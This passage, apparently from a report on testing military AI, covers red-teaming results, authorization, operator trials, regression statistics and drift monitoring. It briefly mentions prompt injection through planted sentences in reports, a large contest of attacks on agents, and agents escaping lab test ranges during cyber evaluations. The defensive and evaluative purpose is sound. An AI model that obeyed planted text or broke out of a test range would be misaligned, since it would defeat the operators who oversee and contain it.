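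The participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some were related to demographics, but gave few other details. CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and to write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the Pentagon. Participants in both exercises seem mostly to have typed their own prompts, so the results are probably a better guide to problems that ordinary users would encounter than to attacks by an enemy who plants text in documents.

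### What a count of flaws can show

If reviewers confirmed at least some of the 800 findings, the models had flaws, and each confirmed finding can become a test case for the next model. But the total doesn't show how often the models fail, because CDAO did not publish the number of prompts. Participants would have found a problem with one in five prompts if they wrote 4,000, but only one in a hundred if they wrote 80,000. The total also doesn't show how serious the flaws were, how many findings were duplicates or which model had the most flaws.

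A civilian exercise reported its results more fully. Chang and colleagues put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table, and published the prompts and their judgements of the answers in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. According to a review of the field, *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, their main result was that 20.1% of responses contained inappropriate content. This is not the failure rate a doctor would see in normal use, because the participants were trying to make the model fail. The models are now old, but a military could copy the method.

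Rates can also mislead when the opponent can keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long contest to attack agents built on 22 models. Of the 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 21 tries. A real attacker would do better by learning from each failure and reusing whatever worked.

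Testers can estimate how many flaws remain if two teams search the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. The method also requires agreement on what counts as the same flaw, which the bounty's judges would have struggled to reach.

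A contest at the hacker conference DEF CON used a clearer standard for what counts as a flaw. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that contestants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document in which developers describe what a model is supposed to do. Before testing, a headquarters could similarly write down what it expects of the summariser, such as mentioning every battalion that moves. A tester would then have to show that the summariser didn't meet a written expectation, which would leave reviewers less to argue about.

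Red-teamers also need to test systems more than once. NIST advises evaluators to adapt their tests as systems change, because new attacks can succeed after developers have dealt with the known ones. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to move beyond pilots and carry out adversarial tests before deployment.

### How a system gets authority to operate

The Pentagon follows its Risk Management Framework when it grants a system authority to operate. The team responsible for the summariser first describes the system, its data and its connections, and rates the harm that would result if somebody stole, altered or blocked the data. It then selects security controls, such as encryption, two-step login and activity logs, from a standard catalogue and records in a security plan how it will put each one in place.

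A security assessor then examines the controls through documents, interviews, scans and tests, and reports which ones work. The team lists in a plan of action the remaining weaknesses and a deadline for fixing each. All these documents go to the authorizing official, a senior official who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, reject it, or allow it to run for a limited time for testing only. Full approval normally has an expiry date.

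Adversarial testing informs the decision to let a system run on a military network, but mainly where it concerns computer security. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) describes a manual, in effect since 25 February 2026, that formalises adversarial testing and the use of cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for practising attacks. The tests measure how well a system prevents, detects and recovers from cyber events, and the results inform the authorizing official. A security test could easily miss the summariser leaving out an armoured column because of a planted sentence, since nobody has broken into anything.

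The security rules being developed for AI also concentrate on protecting the system. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires, covering risks such as tampering, accidental leaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. A separate instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, covers AI that helps write software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, vendors of approved services for proprietary software must promise not to train public models on the government's prompts. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help testers trace a fault to a change of model.

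Approval for one classification level does not carry over to the next. Unclassified, secret and top secret networks have separate servers, connections and staff, and often different authorizing officials. ChatGPT's approval in August was for unclassified work, so a headquarters could not use it to summarise secret reports. The vendor would have to install a copy on the secret network, and the security team would have to assemble and defend a new set of documents. That copy may be an older version of the model, so test results from the unclassified network may not apply to it.

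A platform's approval can also cover many uses that nobody has tested individually. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by mid-2026. Assessors can't plausibly have examined each agent. The approval may show that the platform protects its users' data, but it is no evidence that an agent a user later builds on it gives correct answers.

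### Continuous authorization and reciprocity

Under the usual process, a significant change to a system can require another assessment. Continuous authorization replaces these occasional reviews with constant monitoring. The authorizing official approves how a team builds, checks and defends its software, and the team can then release updates as long as they pass the agreed checks. The official can withdraw the approval if monitoring shows that the risk has grown. Continuous authorization suits models that change every few weeks much better than an approval process that can take more than a year.

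Reciprocity lets one office accept another's approval, or at least its evidence, instead of repeating the assessment. If five commands each wanted the summariser on three networks, separate approvals would require 15 assessments. Full reciprocity would reduce that to three, one for each network. A command relying on another's approval would still have to check its own connections and user accounts.

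War on the Rocks reports that Congress has written both practices into law, but says reciprocity "remains largely aspirational". An authorizing official who accepts another office's approval is still responsible for any breach on his own network, so he has good reason to ask for a new assessment. Emil Michael's October order to study a common security approval for commercial AI on classified networks suggests the Pentagon doesn't have one yet. Some military software teams have used continuous authorization for years, but there appear to be no public figures on how many language-model systems have it.

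The services are automating the approval process. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army's Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026. Vendors can submit code to an Army platform before they bid for a contract, and the platform checks it in near-real time. The Army plans to add frontier AI models to help prioritise fixes. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is also piloting AI agents that take over part of the approval work, including compliance documents. An agent could leave a weakness out of those documents, just as the summariser could leave out a convoy, so an assessor still needs to compare the documents with the actual system.

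Gatekeeper should save vendors a lot of waiting, and an Army official told Mitchell that it does not lower the security requirements. But it checks code, and a language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers that a code scanner can't interpret. Continuous authorization could also let through an update that passes every security check but makes the summaries worse, and a naval command that accepts the Army's approval through reciprocity learns nothing about how well the model summarises naval reports.

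### Classified cyber tests and access before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, could give the government earlier access to new models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

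*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) links the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which proved very good at finding flaws in computer code. The benchmark therefore measures what a model could do to other computers, not how easily someone could fool the model or how well it summarises reports. A high score would still help military testers judge how secure a test range has to be before they run the model there.

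Early access could be more useful to testers than the scores. Scoring the failure-free test for 99.9% success would take three experts just over six working weeks. That is too long for the January strategy's 30-day target, but it would fit into 60 days if testers had written their cases beforehand. But the order doesn't guarantee operational testers any of this time, and vendors can negotiate limits on how the government uses their models.

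The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing funds. A model that is very good at summarising but mediocre at cyberattacks might never qualify as a covered model, so military testers might not get early access to the model they most want to test.

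### Keeping agents inside the test range

In 2026, leading laboratories' test environments failed to contain agents during cyber evaluations. Richard and colleagues attribute the failures disclosed that July to largely ad hoc test practice. Military test ranges should therefore not depend on an agent following its instructions or on a single software barrier. An agent under test should have no physical connection to live networks and no real passwords. Its activity logs should go to a machine it can't reach, and someone outside the range should be able to shut the agent down. Before testers load the agent, a red team should try to break out of the range.

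Containment also protects the test results. An agent that reaches an outside network might find the answer key or get help that it won't have in service, and its score would then not show how well it can do the job. But a sealed range is less realistic, because the agent works with recorded reports and simulated users instead of live ones. Testers can add live, read-only data after the agent has behaved well over many runs in the sealed range. A vendor that offers its model only through its own servers would first have to supply a copy that runs inside the range.

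## Trials with operators under realistic conditions

A summariser that has passed every earlier test may still not help the headquarters, because the watch officer decides which parts of a summary to believe and what to do about them. Testers therefore need an operational test in which officers do their usual work with the system.

### Why a model's score is not the staff's score

Suppose a model is right in a share $p$ of cases. Officers who use it reach the right answer in a share $c$ of the cases where it is right, and in a share $w$ of the cases where it is wrong. The staff's overall accuracy with the model is

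$$pc + (1-p)w$$

A benchmark measures only the model's own accuracy. A hypothetical summariser is right 80% of the time and links each sentence to its source report, so officers catch and correct 60% of its errors. Another is right 90% of the time but gives no links, and officers catch and correct only 10% of its errors. If officers accept 98% of the correct answers from either system, they will be right 90.4% of the time with the first and 89.2% with the second, although the second makes half as many errors.

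The Maven figures that Bloomberg reported in February 2024, 60% compared with 84% for human analysts, have this limitation too. According to a news item on Nordot, they are for identifying tanks, and Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. These are results for image recognition, not for a general-purpose model. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer-vision models find and label potential targets in satellite or drone video.

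The figures also don't show how well soldiers did when they used Maven. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which Maven picked out a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Soldiers who confirmed every label would be right 60% of the time, the same as Maven alone. If they always knew whether to trust Maven or themselves, and the two made mistakes independently, they would be right 94% of the time, because both would be wrong on only 6.4% of pictures (Maven's 40% error rate times the soldiers' 16%). The 94% figure is certainly too high, since a blurred picture is hard for both. No public test appears to show where the soldiers fell between 60% and 94%, and no newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public.

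### How people treat wrong advice

People can accept a machine's bad advice (over-reliance, or automation bias) or reject its good advice (under-reliance, or algorithm aversion). *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person does not follow.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested future officers for both. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most cases they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education,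 who had done the same test in 2022. Cadets changed their answer after 14% of the advice and the public after 23%. (Another measure in the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, which is a similar ratio.)

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, but the switching rates are weak evidence for this. Changing an answer is right when the advice is right, so a low rate could mean good judgement or stubbornness. The cadets also got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the public, who were barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. Stronger evidence is that the cadets' switching depended on whether the experimenters had described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, which made almost no difference for the public.

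The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which no headquarters would tolerate in a real tool. The results therefore probably overstate how well people would catch a real tool's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has read 200 good summaries in a row may be less likely to catch a bad one than a cadet who has just seen several mistakes.

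The West Point study did not use a language model. Experiments with newer AI assistance, which did not involve military staff, suggest that people have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to each of 122 low-confidence questions. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

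AI assistance can also make people less accurate than they would be without it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unaided raters with raters given various kinds of AI assistance. On items the model got wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgement together cut the odds of a correct label by about 54%. A rater with a 50% chance of being right unaided would drop to about 32%. Showing the judgement without the evidence and reasoning lowered the odds by less, and the effect was not statistically significant.

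That suggests that having the model explain itself may not solve the problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, similarly found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *From Text to Trust*, however, found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how the screen presents the explanation. A headquarters that changes the summariser's screen should therefore test its officers with the new screen, even if the model is the same.

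### Setting up a sound trial

A sound trial compares people alone, the model alone and people using the model, all on the same missions. Testers need the people-only results to tell whether the model improved anything, and the model-only results to tell whether the officers' checking improved the summaries or merely delayed them. For the summariser, the model-only result is what would have happened if the headquarters had acted on each summary without an officer checking it.

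An officer can't work through the same scripted night twice, because he will remember what happened. Testers can instead write two nights of similar difficulty. Each crew works one night with the summariser and one without, and the testers draw lots to decide which night gets the summariser and which comes first. If crews could choose, enthusiasts would tend to pick the summariser, and the trial would partly measure their enthusiasm. Every crew also needs enough practice with the summariser beforehand, or the trial will measure how fast people learn to use it.

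The number of crews limits how precisely the trial can measure the summariser's benefit. Suppose the benefit varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 16 crews, the standard error of the average benefit is 20/√16 = 5 points, so the trial can measure it to within about ten points. Asking each crew more questions adds only a little precision, for the same reason that repeating old prompts adds only a little.

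Because the model's answers vary, two crews that ask the same question may read different summaries, and one may do better because its summary was better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* dealt with this by preparing all the answers in advance with commercial AI tools and presenting them as the work of an invented model called Theta. Military testers could use recorded summaries to measure crews' reliance on the model, and the live model to measure how the mission turns out.

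The workload in a trial has to be realistic because checking summaries takes time. An officer with nothing else to do can compare each summary with its sources, but on a real watch he is also answering the phone and preparing the commander's briefing. Testers should also slow or cut the network during part of the trial to see whether the crew can carry on by hand, and whether anyone notices that the summariser has stopped receiving new reports and is still summarising last night's.

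The surest way to find out whether officers catch a model's errors is to plant some. Testers replace a good summary with one that counts the same 11 lorries twice or leaves out an armoured column. Mistakes the model made in earlier tests work best, because invented ones may be easier to spot. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used this method on AI-written plans and drafts, planting errors in three of five tasks. Participants generally judged the flawed work less accurately than the sound work. The experiment also tested prompts designed to make people think before accepting a draft. Participants who got the prompt about assumptions scored lower than those who got none.

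Errors in three tasks out of five would soon make an experienced watch officer suspicious. A trial with a realistic error rate has to be much longer. If one summary in 20 contains an error and a crew reads 40 in a shift, it meets two errors per shift. Measuring the share of errors that crews catch, to within ten percentage points, takes roughly 100 errors, or 50 shifts, and more if some crews are much more careful than others. With errors in a quarter of the summaries, ten shifts would be enough, but the officers would probably be warier than in service.

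### What to measure

The first measure is the mission's outcome, such as whether the headquarters warned a brigade about the column in time. The people who judge this should not know which crews had the summariser. A summary can be flawed without affecting the mission, and a correct one can arrive too late to help.

Testers then count how many planted errors the officers caught, how many they accepted, and how many correct statements they rejected. Testers need the people-only crews for comparison here too. If 50% of crews with the summariser count the convoy twice, compared with 30% of crews without it, the summariser accounts for about 20 percentage points of the double-counting, and the two confusing reports account for the rest.

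Testers should measure the time until the headquarters makes its decision, including time spent checking and correcting the model's output. A summary that appears in ten seconds but takes 15 minutes to verify may save no time. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces a ten-point workload scale for pilots from the 1980s, on which the top score means the pilot abandoned the task. A watch officer could give a similar rating every half hour. High workload is a warning even if the crew caught every error, because they may miss some on a busier night.

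### What Pentagon guidance asks for

The 2024 Department of Defense manual covers much of this for systems other than generative AI. The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating people and machine as a team. Testers must examine which tasks the system takes part in, how usable it is, how often it does its tasks correctly or does something unintended, and how good its instructions are. They must also find out whether users can predict its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

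The manual's list of measures includes workload but defines it as "how much work the system can handle", rather than how hard the operator is working. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The list doesn't require planted errors, random assignment or a group working without the system. A test agency could arguably satisfy it by interviewing officers after an exercise, even though they can't report errors they missed.

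DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it critical to test human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. It recommends doing this during development, when a confusing screen is still easy to change. But DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) says that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Until they are, each program has to choose its own, which makes results hard to compare across programs.

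### Live, virtual and constructive tests

In a live test, real people use real equipment. In a virtual test, real people use simulated equipment, as pilots do in a flight simulator. In a constructive test, the people are simulated too, and a computer moves whole brigades according to rules.

A live test of the summariser would put it in a headquarters during a field exercise, with reports from real patrols and radios that sometimes fail. Testers could check its summaries against position trackers on the vehicles. But other soldiers would play the enemy, and nobody would be afraid of dying. The headquarters could also run the test on only a few nights, so the rare events that matter most might not happen during it.

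A virtual test, with officers at desks reading recorded reports, lets testers give all 16 crews the same two nights and plant the same errors. But the reports tend to be cleaner than real ones, and the officers know that the scenario was designed to test them. A constructive test, in which the officers are simulated, can cover thousands of nights and show when the summariser slows down or which reports it handles badly. It provides no evidence about how much real officers would rely on the summaries, because the programmer sets how often the simulated officer accepts bad ones.

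Manual 5000.101 tells test agencies to combine live, virtual and constructive testing, using simulation to explore failures safely and to cover rare or dangerous conditions. The agencies must also check that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings. For the summariser, testers could sensibly begin with constructive runs to find difficult nights, then recreate those nights in a virtual trial to measure how much officers rely on the summaries. They could then use the few live nights to see whether officers behave the same way in the field.

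### What the Air Force measured

The US Air Force has published more figures than most on AI tools for planning staffs. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) give software teams about two weeks to build tools that help battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. After the first sprint, in spring 2025, Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported a large gain in speed from agentic tools. The table shows the public results from later sprints for people alone, tools alone, and people working with tools.

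| Exercise | People alone | AI tools alone | People using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | No public accuracy figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 48% of plans viable, about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, under a minute | No public accuracy figure |
| MASH, May 2026 | No public figure | No public figure | One captain's estimate of speed |

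DASH 2 came closest to a sound design because crews with AI competed against crews without it at matching weapons to targets. The figures in the table come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and illustrated the kind of fault with a weapon with an infrared sensor being chosen for a target under cloud.

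The official release was more positive. The U.S. Air Force described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though the Air Force believes an adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and a crew checking all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. A commander would want to know whether the crews picked good solutions, but that result doesn't appear to be public.

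DASH 3 had the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account by Henley, reports the 97% and 48% in the table, for plans such as moving aircraft to another base. Seven software teams took part with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. But the figures compare the best tool with the human participants as a whole. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates its lead, as happens when a developer keeps the best of fifty models.

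The conditions were also unusually hard for the human operators. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explains that the organisers gave operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, because certifying new software for classified networks might have taken months. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand, which a staff at war might not have anyone free to do. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

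Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but Henley doesn't report how many plans they checked. Finding none in 100 plans, for example, would rule out only a rate above about 3%. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The lack of observed hallucinations is therefore poor evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of mistake with clouds that the general described after DASH 2.

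Henley also reports that operators' trust in AI rose during DASH 3. One initially sceptical lieutenant called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is encouraging for adoption, but trust should rise only as far as the tool's reliability justifies. Neither published account mentions planted errors, which would have shown whether operators trusted the tools too much. The accounts also don't identify which tools used language models, so the 97% can't be credited to a general-purpose model.

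The newest exercise, MASH, linked three functions so that one tool's output fed the next. The tools identified what the staff could act against, matched weapons or other capabilities to it and generated plans. This is a much harder test than DASH because errors can accumulate across the stages. If each stage were right 90% of the time and nobody corrected anything, all three would be right only 73% of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that "data analysis is ongoing" but that early trends showed much faster decisions. A captain estimated that his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier.

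Part of that gain may have come from a week's practice, and the tools were also changing. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that developers sat directly behind the operators and altered the software in response to their comments, and that the plans improved in the second week. This is a good way to develop software, but it can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of learning to use it. So far, MASH is a demonstration with no published accuracy or error rates.

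There is less public evidence on targeting staffs. Kahn and colleagues repeat a claim that 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two groups worked two decades apart, with different sensors and different targets, so the AI can't explain the whole difference. The figure of 1,000 targets an hour in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* is a goal for the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, not a measured accuracy. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature military planning systems are. Some services may well have run better trials in secret, but the only public evidence on targeting staffs that use language models comes from demonstrations.

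## Testing again after updates, and monitoring in service

A trial with operators measures the summariser as it was that week. Three months later, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the report store will hold thousands of new reports. Testers then have to work out which of their results still apply, even if nobody has told them about a change.

### What can change after approval

Militaries track changes through configuration control, in which staff record the approved version of every part of a system and nobody may change a part without a review. This works well for a radar, whose parts stay the same until somebody replaces them. The table shows how configuration control would work for a summariser that runs on a vendor's servers.

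| What changes | Would configuration control notice? |
|---|---|
| Model version | Only if the vendor announces it |
| Hidden instructions placed before every question | Yes for the headquarters' own, no for the vendor's |
| Safety filters that block some questions or answers | Usually not, if the vendor runs them |
| Tools | Yes for a new tool, no for new data behind an old one |
| Retrieved reports | Yes for new search software, no for each night's reports |
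| Memory | No |

Small changes can matter a good deal. If an engineer adds a hidden instruction to keep summaries short, the model may leave out the armoured column. If the vendor tightens a filter against violent content, the summariser may refuse to summarise the kind of casualty report it handled the week before.

Changes to an agent's memory are the hardest to control. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences and real observations without labeling them, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Nobody retests the agent, because its software hasn't changed. Freezing its memory would preserve the approved configuration but stop it from carrying the picture between watches, which is its job.

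The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing notes that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. It leaves generative AI to later editions.

### Regression testing without exact matches

In regression testing, testers rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse. With ordinary software, they can often compare the new output with a stored copy and treat any difference as a fault. The summariser would fail that test every morning even if nothing had changed, because its output varies from run to run.

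*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes comparing outputs by whether they break the rules, not by whether their text matches. Under this framework, testers keep a small, fixed set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. They rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. They score old and new answers by the same rules, look for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and accept the update or roll it back.

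The old version needs freezing too, with its instructions, settings, reports and memory, so that testers can run it several times as a baseline.

Choosing which cases to rerun is difficult. Programmers can often see which tests use the code they have changed, but a new line in an agent's instructions could affect its answer to any question. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses past results and a partial new run to estimate an agent's score on the full benchmark. The evidence comes mainly from one organisation's benchmark, and the study didn't measure how reliably the method catches a regression before release. A partial run is therefore reasonable for a check during development, but a headquarters should run the full set before it accepts an update.

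### Is a fall from 92% to 89% real?

Suppose the set has 400 cases and testers run each one once with each version of the summariser. The old version gets 368 right (92%) and the new one 356 (89%). Whether this is good evidence of a real fall in accuracy depends on how many cases both versions got right.

If each version answered a different 400 cases, testers can compare the two percentages directly. The average success rate is 90.5%, so

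$$z = \frac{0.92 - 0.89}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.905 \times 0.095 / 400}} \approx 1.45$$

Two equally good versions would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time. That misses the usual 5% threshold.

If both versions answered the same 400 cases, the results are paired, and testers can use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the new version gets 20 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 8 right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no difference, each of these 28 cases would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either version. The chance of 20 or more heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%, so the new version is probably less accurate.

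| Design | Newly wrong | Newly right | Chance of such a fall with no real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each version | Unknown | Unknown | 7% |
| Same cases, 28 results changed | 20 | 8 | 1.8% |
| Same cases, 52 results changed | 32 | 20 | 6% |

The last row has the same net loss of 12 cases, but so many results changed in both directions that the loss is weaker evidence. Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point fall at the 5% threshold, testers need about 1,180 cases per version if the cases differ. They need about 480 if both versions are tested on the same cases and results change as rarely as in the middle row.

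*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it can't show how much the results would differ on a repeat run. If testers ran the old summariser twice on the same 400 cases and 16 results changed, more than half of the 28 changes after the update would probably have happened without it. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points with one run of each case on each version, and would narrow to 1.1 to 4.9 with five runs and the same average fall.

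Testers also have to decide how large a fall matters. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the fall is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size, which testers choose beforehand. With a minimum of two points, the paired fall in the example counts as a regression. But under this rule, a weak test makes a worse update more likely to pass. A program that tested only 50 cases would usually miss a three-point fall and could report that it had found no regression.

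A headquarters could instead put the burden of proof on the new version, accepting it only if the interval rules out a fall of more than two points. The version in the example would fail, but one that matched the old score, with eight cases newly wrong and eight newly right, would narrowly pass.

An overall score can hide damage to one kind of task. If 12 of the 20 newly wrong cases came from a group of 25 about double-counted convoys, accuracy on that group could have fallen by 48 points while the total fell by three. *CASPER* (2026) tracks regressions in groups of related cases because a single failure means little when answers vary and an overall average is too coarse. But testers who check 20 groups at a 5% significance threshold should expect one false alarm by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of groups reduces false alarms but causes testers to miss more real falls.

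### What to log and who labels the errors

Regression tests cover only changes that somebody knows about, so staff have to monitor the system in use to catch the others. CDAO told testers in 2024 that testing "cannot stop at deployment", and listed model registries, which record versions, among the tools that make results traceable. Monitoring methods are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that practitioners still struggle to detect drift and to keep logs across many connected servers. How often to check and how much of the work to leave to users are still open questions.

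A useful log for the summariser records the question, the model version, the hidden instructions and settings, the passages that the search returned, the summary and any corrections the officer made. The passages are especially important because, if the armoured column is missing from a summary, they show whether the model left it out or never received the report. For an agent, the log should also include every tool call and the contents of memory at the time. Testers can then replay a run using the recorded tool responses instead of live ones. Richard and colleagues caution that a replay reproduces only what the log captured, not the whole deployed system.

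Experts can label many errors in a summary the same day by comparing it with its source reports. Finding out whether the reports were true may take weeks, perhaps until a reconnaissance flight or a captured document shows where an enemy column went. By then the vendor may have changed the model twice, so the log has to link each late label to the version that wrote the summary. For an agent that proposes plans, testers may never find out how good the proposals were, because the staff carries out one plan and doesn't learn how the others would have gone.

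The experts should check a random sample of summaries as well as the ones officers complain about, or they will miss most omissions. Checking 20 summaries a day at 15 minutes each takes five hours of expert time, which a headquarters may struggle to spare in wartime.

### Flagging drift and rolling back

Drift is a gradual or unannounced change in how a system behaves. Suppose 5% of summaries normally fail the experts' check, or about seven of the 140 they read each week. If they raise an alarm at 13 or more failures in a week, they will get a false alarm about once in 42 weeks. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, they have about a 65% chance of noticing in the first week. A rise from 5% to 6% could easily go unnoticed for months.

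Software can monitor signs that need no labels, such as shorter summaries, more refusals or fewer reports cited. But these also change when the fighting changes. On the night of an offensive, every measure might shift even though the summariser is working normally.

Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system as approved, and giving it a sample of the questions put to the live system. If both systems' answers change, the cause is probably the night's reports, but if only the live system's answers change, its memory, instructions or model may have drifted. The twin needs its own servers, and a headquarters that rents its model can keep a twin only as long as the vendor keeps the old version running.

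To roll back, engineers restore the earlier model with the instructions, filters and search software that testers approved alongside it. They should then rerun the frozen cases, because the report store has changed since the old version was last in use. Restoring the old model doesn't correct briefings and orders that relied on the faulty summaries, so the staff also has to find those.

Rolling back an agent's memory is harder because a snapshot from before the fault also lacks everything useful the agent has learned since, including officers' corrections. If the agent has passed a false belief to other agents, engineers also have to trace and correct every copy of it. Richard and colleagues note that damage can build up before engineers correct them all.

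### What is known about monitoring on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August, and more ChatGPT features are to follow over time (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to "experiment, iterate, and deploy capabilities faster than our adversaries can adapt".

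Public instructions leave most of the checking to users. The Marine Corps' January 2026 message, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, describes a platform under continuous development. Marines are accountable for anything they produce with the platform and must verify its output before using it. They can report problems and send feedback by email. The platform keeps chat histories, but the message does not mention drift checks, notice of model changes or rollback. According to the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, Marines can face discipline for entering personal, health or classified information, but this rule protects data and does not address the quality of answers.

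The Pentagon may well do more monitoring than it has disclosed. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), apparently an Army memorandum, requires system owners to capture prompts and AI-generated content as potential official records. USAi, the civilian government's AI portal, is more open with its users about monitoring. Under its *Rules of Behavior*, authorised staff may log, monitor and audit everything users enter and receive. But a log kept for security or record-keeping doesn't reveal wrong answers unless somebody checks it.

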